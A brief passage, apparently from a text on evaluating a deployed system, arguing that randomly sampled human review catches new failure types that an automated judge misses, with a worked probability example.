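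The random sample is much better at revealing a sudden failure that the judge doesn't recognise. If an update caused a new kind of error in 1% of replies, reviewers who recognise half of the errors would have a 92% chance of finding at least one in the first day's sample of 500 replies.
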